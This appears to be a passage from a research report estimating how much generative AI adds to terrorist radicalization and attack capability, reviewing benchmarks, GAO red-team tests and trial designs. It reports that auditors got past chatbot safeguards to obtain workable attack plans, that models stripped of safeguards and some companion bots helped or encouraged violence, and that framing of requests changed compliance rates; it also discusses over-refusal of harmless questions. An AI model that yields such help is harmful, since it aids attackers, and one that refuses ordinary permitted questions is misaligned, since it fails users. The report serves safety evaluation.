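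The estimate also depends on the baseline the analyst chooses. Kapoor and colleagues note that it can be today's situation or a hypothetical one, such as a more restricted release. For a company about to publish a new open model, the relevant baseline includes every model that people can already download, so the release may add very little harm. A legislature considering rules for the whole industry needs to compare against a world with much less AI. If each company compares its model only with the previous one, every release can look harmless while the total harm grows.

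Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh harms against benefits and cannot cover unforeseen risks. It also supplies no numbers.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are all illustrative. Ten million people see AI-made extremist material, and nine million of them would have seen human-made material anyway. Support for violence follows a normal distribution, and violent intent means a score more than 3.09 standard deviations above the average. About 0.1 percent of people, or 1,001 in a million, score above that line to begin with.

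Each new viewer's score then rises permanently by 0.08 standard deviations, the pooled estimate from the experiments that Wolfowicz and colleagues reviewed. This raises the number of people above the line among the one million new viewers from 1,001 to 1,306, an increase of about 305. If AI material is exactly as persuasive as human-made material, the number above the line among the other nine million does not change.

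A very small advantage for AI material changes this result. If human-made material shifts people by 0.08 and AI material by 0.09, the nine million add about 390 people and the new viewers now add about 350, roughly 740 in total. More than half of the added harm then comes from people who would have seen propaganda with or without AI.

The interval around the 0.08 estimate ran from −0.03 to 0.19, so the table repeats the calculation for both ends. It also uses an assumed rate of 1 in 1,000 for moving to action.

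| Shift from human-made material | Added people with intent, AI equally persuasive | Added people with intent, AI shift 0.01 higher | Added attackers, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | −97 | 215 | −0.1 and 0.2 |
| 0.08 | 305 | 742 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| 0.19 | 865 | 1,469 | 0.9 and 1.5 |

An expected 0.3 additional attackers per campaign means about three for every ten campaigns of this size. If half of them fail, as in the EU last year, that leaves about 0.15 completed attacks per campaign.

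In the top row, the propaganda puts people off on average, yet an AI version that puts them off slightly less still increases the number with violent intent. But with a human shift of 0.08 and an AI shift of 0.07, about 120 fewer of the ten million people would be above the line than in a world without AI, because weaker material would have replaced stronger material for nine million viewers. Studies have found AI-written propaganda roughly as persuasive as the human kind, but all were far too small to detect a difference of 0.01, so current evidence doesn't show whether displacement raises or lowers the total.

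### From intent to an attempt

No study supplies the 1 in 1,000 figure. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why does radicalization usually not lead to terrorist violence* notes that until recently researchers had done little empirical research on the gap between radical ideas and radical behavior. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest roughly 1 in 100, but their figure covers everyone who justifies violence. How often people act on other extreme thoughts varies widely. They cite surveys in which about 45 percent of college students reported suicidal thoughts and 5 percent had attempted suicide, or one person for every nine with such thoughts. In another survey, as many as 91 percent of students reported homicidal thoughts, and almost none of them will ever kill anyone.

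In the example, the base rate of 1 in 1,000 implies about ten attackers in a population of ten million before anyone sees any propaganda. Last year the EU had 11 terrorism arrests and one attack per ten million people. The assumed rate is therefore reasonable if "attacker" means anyone the police would arrest for terrorism, but too high, at least over a single year, if it means someone who tries to carry out an attack.

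The passage rate also has to match where the line for intent is drawn. In the 2025 American survey, 1.8 percent of adults said they were very or completely willing to kill for an important political objective. If the line is drawn there, the same shift of 0.08 moves about 3,850 of the million new viewers over it, more than twelve times as many as before. But the number of attackers in the population is unchanged, so only about 1 in 18,000 people above the new line can go on to attack. This gives about 0.2 added attackers instead of 0.3. Combining a broad definition of intent with a passage rate from a narrow one would make the estimate far too high.

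The lasting shift of 0.08 used in the example may be too large. It implies a rise from 1,001 to 1,306, or about 30 percent. Full reception of RTLM in Rwanda raised prosecutions by about 65 percent, and that station had the backing of a government and militias. Ordinary exposure to online propaganda seems unlikely to have almost half that effect on violent intent.

### Which assumptions matter most

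The estimate depends most on the assumption that everyone shifts by the same amount. The average shift would still be 0.08 standard deviations if four viewers in a hundred moved by two standard deviations and the other 96 did not move, but about 5,500 of the new viewers would then cross the line instead of 305. If only people with moderate views shifted, and those close to the line had already made up their minds, almost nobody would cross. The experiments provide only weak evidence about which is closer to the truth. The effect was somewhat larger, 0.13, among people high in trait aggression, who probably include more people near the line.

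How long the shift lasts matters nearly as much, and the propaganda experiments provide no estimate of it. In the debater and canvasser experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 14 percent of the AI's effect on opinion remained after five to ten months. If the shift from propaganda faded as much, the 305 would fall to about 40. A temporary shift can still contribute to an attack if it comes at the wrong moment, but someone who intends violence for a week has less time to act than someone who intends it for years.

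The shape of the curve matters less, but it still changes the estimate by a factor of two. A logistic distribution looks much like a normal one in the middle but has more people at the extremes. With the line again set at the top 0.1 percent, a shift of 0.08 adds about 155 people instead of 305, because fewer people are just below the line. Nobody knows which curve describes violent intent, since surveys rarely include enough people with extreme views to show the shape of the tail.

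The calculation also assumes that passage and completion are the same with and without AI, which is correct only if AI only persuades. Operational help changes both terms for everyone with violent intent, including people who have never read AI-written propaganda. In the example, about 13,000 people are above the line and 13 of them attempt an attack. If help from AI raised the completion rate from 50 to 55 percent, it would add 0.65 completed attacks, more than four times the 0.15 added by persuasion. The 5-point rise is invented, but the comparison shows why the two kinds of harm need separate estimates.

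### The case that AI adds little

Three security researchers at Coventry University argued in May 2026 that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without changing the nature of the threat. They note that leaders warned that terrorists would use weapons of mass destruction, and later that they would mount devastating cyberattacks, but attackers turned to knives and vehicles instead. Governments have limited money and attention, they add, so devoting either to an imagined threat leaves less for real ones. Their argument about propaganda has three premises, some better supported by the evidence than others.

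One premise, which hardly anyone disputes, is that propaganda is already plentiful. AI lets terrorists produce more of it, but it does the same for everyone else who wants an audience, including those working against them. Global Issues' *Terrorist propaganda is outpacing global efforts to stop it, UN report finds* (2026) describes propaganda as part of how groups now recruit, raise money and govern territory, with governments struggling to keep up. The UN report presents this as a reason for alarm, while the Coventry researchers expect a further increase to have little effect. Both could be right, because the total harm can be large even if one more video adds almost nothing.

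But even abundant material does not help a group reach people who cannot read it until someone translates it. All 305 people in the first version of the example come from the one in ten viewers whom human-made propaganda would not have reached. If that share were three in ten, the added harm would triple. No study has measured this share for AI-made material, so the premise is well supported as a description of the supply but only plausible as a claim about individual viewers.

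Another premise is that attention is scarce. The Coventry researchers cite the economist Herbert Simon, who observed in 1971 that when information is abundant, attention becomes the limit. The AI persuasion experiments fit this premise well. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a piece of digital content varies far more than how persuasive it is, so reach can matter more than quality. The conversations in their experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is hard to achieve with unpaid participants. In another study, AI conversations before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland moved voters several times as much as typical political ads. The difficulty of holding people's attention may be why Tadepalli finds no real-world counterpart to such studies.

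Scarce attention limits the effect of leaflets and videos that compete with everything else in a person's feed. It matters much less for someone who searches for extremist material, and hardly at all for someone who opens a chatbot every night to talk about his grievance, because he has already decided to engage.

The remaining premise is that people filter what they read through their existing beliefs and the people around them. The Coventry researchers reject the old idea that a message directly changes whoever receives it, and describe radicalization as a human and social process that nobody has shown how to automate. Research on recruitment through friends and relatives supports them. McCauley and Moskalenko also summarize a comparison of 58 al-Qaeda-inspired terrorists with 28 nonviolent radicals that supports this view. Both groups tended to distrust the government and feel excluded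 from society, but those who became violent often did so through peer pressure and a code of honor in which violence earned status.

This premise is strongest for people who join groups and weakest for those who act alone, because someone with no friends has nobody to tell them that a video is nonsense.

### Small pushes that add up

In July the director of Tech Against Terrorism replied in the same journal, accepting nearly all of the Coventry researchers' reasoning but drawing a different conclusion. He argued that if terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and hard to detect, an open model with its safeguards removed suits them very well, since no company can log the conversations or close the account. This is a strong point about who will have access to AI, but it applies to operational help at least as much as to persuasion.

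The director's other argument concerns marginal harm. He wrote that someone who is radicalizing alone may receive many small pushes from a chatbot. It might sharpen their reasons for choosing a target, correct a mistake, talk them out of a doubt, or make them feel that somebody takes their plan seriously, and these effects would compound over a long exchange. People who say that the same information was always available online, in his view, imagine instead a single answer that turns a harmless person into a dangerous one. He puts more weight on people who radicalize alone than on organized groups, and he regards court cases as a lagging indicator because they reflect conduct from months or years earlier.

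If he is right, the example above measures the wrong thing, because it gives each viewer one shift, whereas his argument is about one person and hundreds of exchanges. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that accumulation depends not only on the number of small failures but also on timing, repetition and how an earlier exchange changes a later decision. Multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations could therefore give an estimate that is much too low, or much too high if the effects fade or the user stops listening.

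The few relevant experiments do not show compounding. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested eight weeks of covert arguments and found that they moved opinion very little, but those arguments opposed the users' views instead of reinforcing them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested reinforcement more directly. Participants talked with an AI that tried either to strengthen or to weaken the views they had just stated on subjects such as housing and immigration. When the AI argued against their views, participants became less confident in them for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that it could make participants more confident.

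That result is evidence against the idea that a chatbot's agreement readily hardens opinions, though it may not apply to the people the director has in mind. Most participants in a housing policy study are not isolated or angry, and they did not choose the chatbot because it took their side. Chatbots did raise belief in conspiracy theories, but among people who had been unsure, and within a single conversation.

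His argument also does not require a chatbot to change anyone's opinion, since it might only make someone already committed more likely to act. Suppose that 1,000 of the 13,000 people above the line in the example confide in a chatbot, and that it doubles their chance of attempting an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. That adds one attacker on average, more than three times as many as the new propaganda added by reaching a million people. If the chatbot instead dissuaded half of the would-be attackers in this group, there would be 0.5 fewer on average. Researchers have not measured the effect in either direction, and the petition experiments are the nearest evidence that conversation can affect whether people act on their views.

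## What current tests of AI models measure

In the best-known tests of AI models on extremism, researchers write requests or messages, send them to a model and grade the replies, without involving anyone who might become a terrorist. These tests cover only production, the first of the six steps from a text to an attack. They can show whether a model's safeguards work, but not whether its answers would change what anyone believes or does.

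| Test | What goes in | What the testers grade | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark | Single requests based on terrorist activity | Whether the answer gives usable help | Web search results |
| Killer Apps | Messages from fictional teenagers planning violence | Help, refusal or encouragement | Other chatbots |
| XGUARD | Prompts based on news and social media | Severity of the content, from 0 to 4 | Other models, and models with added defenses |
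| Covert tests by US government auditors | Hours of requests for an attack plan | Whether the plan would work | None |
| Conversation tests by Dukić and colleagues | Conversations led by analysts | Type of reply, and risk from 1 to 5 | Other chatbots |
| Elevate | Conversations with a simulated vulnerable user | Each conversation, against a rubric | Other chatbots |

### The comparison with a web search

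Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (July 2026) presents the first results of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. The organization sent almost 2,500 requests to 27 models, with no follow-up questions, and graded the answers. About a third of the answers gave what it calls usable uplift, meaning help beyond what is easy to find by searching the web. The German broadcaster DW puts the share at 32 percent of more than 2,300 requests.

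Models refused outright in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. A grader who read only the opening words would have put the refusal rate at 72 percent.

Unlike the others, this benchmark compares a model's answers with the results of a web search. For each request, software ran matching searches and collected what a competent person could have found in a similar amount of time. The organization then graded how much the model's answer added. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about explosives or about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material that went beyond the search results. Nine gave technically accurate instructions.

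The benchmark compares the information a chatbot provides with what a competent searcher could find in the time available. For some requests, the searcher would have found less, which partly answers the objection that everything a chatbot tells a terrorist was already online. But nobody used either set of information, so the benchmark measures potential rather than realized uplift.

Suppose a model's instructions would raise a novice's chance of building a working device from 10 to 20 percent if he followed them exactly. If he can't get the materials or doesn't trust the answer, his chance stays at 10 percent. The potential uplift is 10 percentage points, but the realized uplift is zero. Realized uplift could also be larger than one would estimate from the grade, because a real user can ask follow-up questions.

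Web search is also only one alternative. A plotter may have a manual, an experienced friend or a different chatbot, and the model's added help could look smaller compared with any of these.

The search baseline works much less well for persuasion than for instructions, which are either easy to find or not. A search for propaganda turns up plenty of sermons and videos, and graders cannot tell by comparing texts whether an AI-written one would win over more of the people who see it.

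### What the one-third figure depends on

Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor because it used only single requests in English and covered 26 of 151 kinds of misuse. The results are reasonable as a floor on what a persistent user could get from these models, but one-third is not a minimum for anything outside the test, because the figure depends on the mix of requests the designers chose. Models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, so a benchmark with more questions about explosives would probably have produced a lower overall figure.

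Models also complied 17 percent of the time or 42 percent of the time depending on the reason given for a request, even though its technical content was the same. Nobody knows which reasons real plotters give, or how often they give each one.

The choice of models also affects the overall rate. Two of the 27 were open models with their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. If nearly all of those answers counted as usable, and every model received the same number of requests, the rate for the other 25 would be about 27 percent.

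Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. The two altered models and two from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. Large gaps like this one are probably real, but small differences in the ranking mean little, because each model gave only about 90 answers and chance alone could shift a rate of one-third by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

### One bad answer in hundreds

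By October the benchmark covered more than 130 models and hundreds of requests, and three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model fails if it scores below 90 out of 100 or gives even "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject."

The second rule is strict. A model that gives a complete answer to an average of one in 200 requests about mass-casualty attacks has a 63 percent chance of failing if it receives 200 such requests. A strict rule makes sense for a safeguard, since one good answer may be all an attacker needs. But "three in five failed" means only that three in five models gave at least one complete answer, and it is easy to misread it as saying that three in five usually help terrorists.

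The failure rate also depends on which models the organization tested. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that all the models whose safeguards had been removed failed. Including more of these models would have raised the failure rate even if no company's product had become less safe.

The most convincing result comes from comparing two versions of one model. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 in its original form and about 3 after someone removed its safeguards. The altered version gave detailed answers about attacks, terrorist financing and radicalization, which the original had refused to give. Because the underlying model was the same, the difference is good evidence of what the safeguards did. It is weaker evidence of how useful the answers were, since this is a small model from 2024 and a detailed answer can still be wrong.

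The organization also counted more than 29,000 repositories advertising uncensored models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This count measures the supply of such models. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the organization found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models it tested. Groups could be using them privately on their own computers, where researchers would not see the activity.

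### Help, encouragement and severity

*Killer Apps*, a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes tests in which eight of ten chatbots helped fictional teenagers plan attacks. It does not compare that help with what a search engine would have provided. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in more than half of cases, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Claude discouraged violence in 76 percent of its responses. Character.AI, a companion app, actively encouraged violence in seven cases.

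Those seven cases are the part of the report closest to radicalization. A reply that tells an angry boy to go ahead may contain no information, so a grader looking for operational help would pass it, while a reply that answers a question about rifles may do nothing to make violence seem justified. Counting both as "unsafe" produces a total that is hard to use for estimating either kind of harm.

XGUARD, a benchmark published in 2025, grades the severity of a model's answers instead of counting failures. It has 3,840 prompts based on news and social media, and it rates each answer on a five-level scale from 0 to 4, with 4 the most dangerous. The scale can distinguish two models with the same failure rate, for example if each gives ten unsafe answers in a hundred but one model's are all at level 1 and the other's are all at level 4.

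But the levels describe the text, and nobody has shown that a level 4 answer persuades more people than a level 2 answer. The level 2 answer may often persuade more. The Islamic State's most brutal videos would presumably be rated at a higher level than its material about comradeship and free housing, but the milder material, not the brutal videos, won support on Twitter.

### Auditors who asked for attack plans

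The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) also checked whether the help would work. In spring 2026, its staff asked the four most popular chatbots for attack plans without telling the companies. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a bombing and two to an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that all four produced a plan in less than 12 hours. The staff triggered safeguards in all four, such as refusals or a suspended account, but got around them each time.

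The auditors checked the plans through their own research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attacks would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Their confirmation is much stronger evidence of the plans' quality than a grade on a rubric.

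GAO's test does not measure uplift. No second team tried to make the same plans with a search engine, so it is unclear whether the chatbots saved the auditors weeks or an afternoon. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The auditors also stopped at making plans, so the test does not cover what can go wrong when someone tries to carry one out.

Each chatbot had only one test, and the scenarios differed, so the results cannot show which is safest. Anthropic objected to the comparison between models. The auditors and one company also disagreed about how to count the results. The auditors had sent the company more than 300 prompts, and its representatives said that a third of the answers were benign, a third were refusals and a third steered the user toward something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that his team had still got the information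 it wanted.

Walsh's point is more useful for judging a safeguard against a determined attacker, who needs one success and can ignore the refusals. The company's figures would be more useful for predicting what happens to someone who asks once and gives up. Those figures also don't account for the answers that made up the plan, so either the split was rough or some of the answers that the company called benign were useful to the auditors.

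GAO did this work for Senator Maggie Hassan, who said that a terrorist could now "walk away with a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack. The tests support her on that narrow point, but they provide no evidence about radicalization, because the testers posed throughout as people who had already decided to attack.

### Conversations that last ten turns

A single request poorly represents a lonely user who talks to a chatbot every night, so Dukić and colleagues tested conversations. They tested ten systems on three subjects: antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Analysts played users at three stages, from curiosity about extremist ideas to a wish to act on them.

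For each combination, two analysts held separate conversations with the system, starting from the same two messages and continuing for up to ten turns. Both then rated the replies in both conversations from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk) and met to settle their differences. They averaged their scores when they could not agree, which happened for fewer than a hundred of about 1,800 replies.

Most of the high-risk replies came from Arya, a chatbot from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Arya gave 162 high-risk replies out of 180, so people looking for a chatbot that expresses their hatreds can evidently find one. The nine mainstream systems gave high-risk replies about one time in 30.

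The companion chatbots Nomi and Replika mainly accepted what the user said without challenge in 49 and 43 percent of their replies, compared with 3 to 7 percent for the general-purpose chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. The two groups overlap, since Gemini, a general-purpose chatbot, did so in 24 percent of its replies and Character.AI, a companion, in 21 percent.

The average risk score for mainstream systems rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. A score of 2 means the chatbot engaged mildly with the subject without endorsing harmful beliefs. High-risk replies were rare, so the rise probably reflects more replies at levels 2 and 3, with few that urged violence.

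Dukić and colleagues suggest that safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on, but the later messages may also have been harder to answer well. After the opening messages, analysts could write their own, and they had instructions to press harder when a system accepted a harmful idea or contradicted itself. Sending a system the same late message at the start of a new conversation would help to separate the two explanations.

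The wording of the scale is also a problem. A score of 3 means that a reply "increases cognitive or emotional proximity to harm," and a 4 means meaningful escalation toward it. Both scores describe effects on a user, but the only users were analysts doing their jobs, and the raters could judge only from the text. The researchers acknowledge that there is little data on how such conversations relate to real-world action.

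Even so, these tests are more relevant to persuasion than requests for attack plans are. In the riskier replies, the most common harm was agreement with a conspiracy theory, ahead of direct incitement. Experiments with human participants have shown that a chatbot can increase belief in conspiracy theories within one conversation, but they have not shown that this increases support for violence.

The conversation tests also record protective behavior, which an estimate of net harm should account for. More than half of the mainstream replies challenged or redirected the user. Claude was the only system that consistently calmed conversations while recognizing signs of radicalization.

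### Majority verdicts

Elevate, a benchmark from the Christchurch Call Foundation, tests 11 chatbots. The foundation grew out of the international response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand. The benchmark's designers described their method during development in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* They use research into open sources to write messages that someone vulnerable to radicalization might send, and have a panel of experts check that the messages are realistic. A simulated user then talks to the chatbot, and the whole conversation is scored against a rubric.

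Scoring a whole conversation, rather than each reply separately, takes context into account. A chatbot might acknowledge a user's anger in its second reply and challenge his conclusion in the fifth, and the second reply alone could look like approval. But a single score makes it harder to see where a conversation went wrong.

Human judges decide the verdicts by majority, which reduces careless errors. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. Voting doesn't correct mistakes that the judges share. If they all believe that sympathy encourages extremists, but it actually keeps extremists talking to someone who disagrees with them, the judges' unanimous verdict will be wrong.

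A simulated user also has no beliefs to change. If its messages grow more extreme as the chatbot agrees with it, that results from how the test's designers built the simulated user. The conversation can show that a chatbot missed a warning sign, but not how the reply would affect a real person, who might laugh at it or close the app.

### What developers object to

OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and some of OpenAI's cooperated with requests to plan terrorist attacks. According to The Decoder, both companies stressed that such tests are artificial and may not reflect how models behave in ordinary use. Anthropic added that its setup may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage in some tasks.

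Pressing a chatbot for an attack plan is a poor way to predict how often chatbots help terrorists, because hardly any users ask for such a plan and the testers choose how hard to push. This kind of test can still show that a safeguard failed, because a safeguard against attackers has to hold up under deliberate pressure.

Companies also say that their defenses don't depend on a single answer from a model. Anthropic, for example, told GAO that it uses several layers of protection because it assumes any one of them can be defeated. A benchmark that grades only text doesn't test some of those layers, such as the monitoring that leads a company to close an account. GAO's method included them, and its staff still obtained the plans they sought.

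All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the spring. That is plausible, given how often they release new models, and it limits how long these scores stay useful. Rerunning the same prompts on the new versions would test the claim, but outsiders cannot do this because GAO withheld its prompts for safety reasons. Withholding them also has a benefit, because a company that knew the prompts could train its model to refuse those and little else.

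The main strength of output tests is that they are easy to repeat. They are cheap, put no volunteers at risk, and can detect a weakened safeguard before a model is released. The drop in Llama's score from 97 to 3 can be interpreted without a theory of radicalization. Output tests have also covered more than 130 models, too many for an experiment on people.

A test made up entirely of harmful requests gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything, even though such a model would be useless to a content moderator or a worried parent who needs to know what a slogan means. The Decoder gives an example from another subject, in which Claude models avoided false statements by declining to answer as many as 70 percent of questions. A benchmark of safeguards also needs to include harmless questions about extremism and penalize models for refusing them.

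### Extremism in company safety frameworks

Large developers publish frameworks that name the dangerous abilities they test for before a release. These frameworks have covered terrorism mostly in connection with weapons. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion and kept biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

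The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI that does AI research. It mentioned highly persuasive models as a possible risk but left them out of its commitments, on the grounds that the ability was not yet well enough understood.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale. Because it refers to additional harm, the threshold is close in form to marginal harm.

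All three companies ban the promotion of terrorism in their usage policies and train their models to refuse it, but they differ in what they have to measure. A usage policy leads a company to test a model's output, such as whether it declines to write a manifesto, while a threshold for manipulation leads it to test whether people who talk to the model change their minds.

Government reviews have a similar gap. According to Tech Against Terrorism, Western governments now press developers to submit models for security checks before release, but the checks focus on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The organization wants terrorist misuse to have its own category. Adding tests for operational help would be a modest change because the benchmark already exists. Tests for radicalization would be harder to develop, and a chatbot that moved only a few people toward violence might never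 meet a threshold set at severe harm.

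## Designing studies that measure uplift in people

To measure uplift, researchers have to give a model to some people, withhold it from others and compare the two groups. Biosecurity researchers already do this in randomized uplift trials, where they give an AI model to randomly chosen participants, leave the rest with only the internet and assign everyone the same tasks. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a difference too large to be chance is probably due to the model. AI developers also run these trials, as Anthropic did with virology protocols for its model Claude Mythos Preview.

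### A trial in a biology laboratory

The largest public trial of laboratory work lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and set them a series of biology tasks. They gave 77 participants access to leading AI models and the internet, and blocked AI for the other 76. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

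Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By a rough calculation, AI would have had to triple the success rate, to about one in five, for a trial of this size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also tended to get further through the steps of a task, even when they did not finish.

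AI helped much more with work at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), it raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Someone who had seen only that result would have overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory. Participants' impressions were also unreliable. As the laboratory trial went on, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. A plotter's own account of how much a chatbot helped him deserves similar caution.

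The trial's result may already be out of date, although a September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), still cites it as evidence on laboratory work. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found from the participants' conversations that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, published an account by one of the people who ran the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was under way. The account proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use in between.

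Even a precise measurement of uplift would not translate directly into an estimate of harm. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Their estimate is a judgment, but it makes sense that harm would rise less than skill, since an attacker needs more than skill.

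The design works fairly well for measuring operational help with terrorism. The US government's auditors could also have measured uplift in planning when they tested safeguards. They would have needed a second team with only a search engine, and experts to grade both teams' plans without knowing which team wrote which.

### When the outcome is a belief

A trial of persuasion can use the same random assignment, but success is harder to define. An assessor can check whether a laboratory task worked, whereas researchers have to infer beliefs from what people say and do. Participants who guess the study's purpose may give the answer they think the researchers want, and others may hide a view that could get them into trouble.

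The comparison is also harder to choose than in a study of laboratory tasks. A novice who wants to finish a laboratory task will search the internet if he has no AI, so internet search is the obvious comparison. Someone who comes across an AI-written extremist leaflet may not have been looking for anything. Without it, he might have seen a human-written leaflet, talked to a friend or watched football, and each of these comparisons gives a different estimate of uplift.

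The largest difference is ethical. Participants in the biology trial worked on tasks that stood in for dangerous ones, so their success harmed nobody. In a trial of extremist persuasion, a successful treatment leaves a participant more willing to support violence, which is the harm the research is meant to help prevent.

### A trial of extremist persuasion

A useful trial would randomly assign adults to one of five kinds of material: AI-written extremist text, existing human propaganda, a conversation with an AI, a conversation with a person, or something neutral. All the extremist material would argue for the same few positions. The neutral group should be twice as large as the others, with half reading an unrelated article and half chatting about an unrelated subject, because a long chat on any subject may affect people's answers.

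| Comparison | What the difference identifies |
|---|---|
| Human propaganda and neutral text | The effect of propaganda that already exists |
| AI text and neutral text | The effect of AI text on people who would otherwise have seen nothing extremist |
| AI text and human propaganda | The change in effect when AI text displaces human text |
| AI conversation and neutral chat | The effect of a chatbot that argues for violence |
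| AI conversation and AI text | What conversation adds to a written argument |
| AI conversation and human conversation | Whether a chatbot persuades more or less than a person does |

The studies of moral arguments for fighting and dying did not report the third comparison, which tests AI text against human-written text. To make this comparison fair, researchers should take human propaganda that circulated widely, use dozens of items of each kind, and edit the AI text only as much as a real propagandist would. They should not use participants' answers to pick the best AI items, because doing so biased one of the comparisons in the experiment with GPT-3 articles.

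The human conversations would be with strangers, because researchers can't randomly assign people radical relatives or friends. The last comparison would therefore not show how a chatbot compares with a cousin or an old friend.

The main outcome should be violent intention, measured on a tested scale. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) drew on a scale that Moskalenko and McCauley published in 2009, which separates activism from radicalism. The distinction matters because a text that makes people want to march, vote or donate has not radicalized them. Participants should also answer the same questions some days before the trial, so that researchers can see whether everyone shifted slightly or a few people shifted a lot, which the older media experiments could not show.

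A harmless measure of behavior would help researchers check participants' questionnaire answers. For example, researchers could give participants a small bonus and let them donate some of it to a charity for victims of political violence. They could also offer a link to more material from the same source, count the clicks, and send anyone who clicks to an explanation of the study instead. Both measures require slightly more effort or commitment than ticking a box, though neither measures violence.

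A second survey several weeks later would show how much of any change lasted. At the end, the researchers would explain to every participant what the material was, who made it and what was false in it.

### How many people a trial needs

The power of a study is the chance that it detects an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent and use a two-sided 5 percent test, which means accepting a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when there is none. To compare the averages of two groups, they then need this many people in each:

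n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true difference in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent test and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Because d is squared, an effect half as large needs four times as many people. For a difference between two proportions, p₁ and p₂, the formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Difference to detect | People needed per arm |
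|---|---|
| 0.08 standard deviations | About 2,450 |
| 0.02 standard deviations | About 39,200 |
| 0.01 standard deviations | About 157,000 |
| A rise in violence from 1 to 1.5 per 100,000 people | About 7.8 million |

A study could feasibly recruit enough people to detect an effect of 0.08, the pooled estimate from the older experiments. With four extremist arms and a neutral group twice the size of each, it would need about 14,700 people, far fewer than some AI persuasion experiments have recruited. The human conversations would be the hardest part to staff, because 2,450 of them at 14 minutes each would take about 570 hours, and the researchers would have to find people willing to spend that time arguing for political violence.

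A trial of this size could show whether AI-written propaganda works, but probably not whether it works better than human-written propaganda. In the worked example of added harm, an advantage of 0.01 standard deviations for AI text more than doubled the number of added people with violent intent. Detecting that advantage would require about 157,000 readers for each kind of text. A smaller trial that found "no significant difference" would not rule it out.

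Measuring attitudes beforehand reduces the number of participants needed. If earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones roughly halves the sample, from 2,450 to 1,250 per arm. The Austrian panel study lost about a third of its participants between waves. With that much dropout, researchers would have to start with about 3,700 people per arm to end with 2,450. Fading effects could increase the sample far more. If only a seventh of a 0.08 effect remained at the follow-up, roughly as happened with opinions in the experiment with debaters and canvassers, the follow-up would need more than 100,000 people per arm.

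The average may also be the wrong thing to measure, since the danger comes from the few people at the extreme. Suppose researchers count only participants who say they are very or completely willing to kill for a political objective, as 1.8 percent of American adults did in 2025. If everyone's score shifts by 0.08, that share rises to about 2.2 percent, and researchers would need about 20,700 people per arm to detect the rise.

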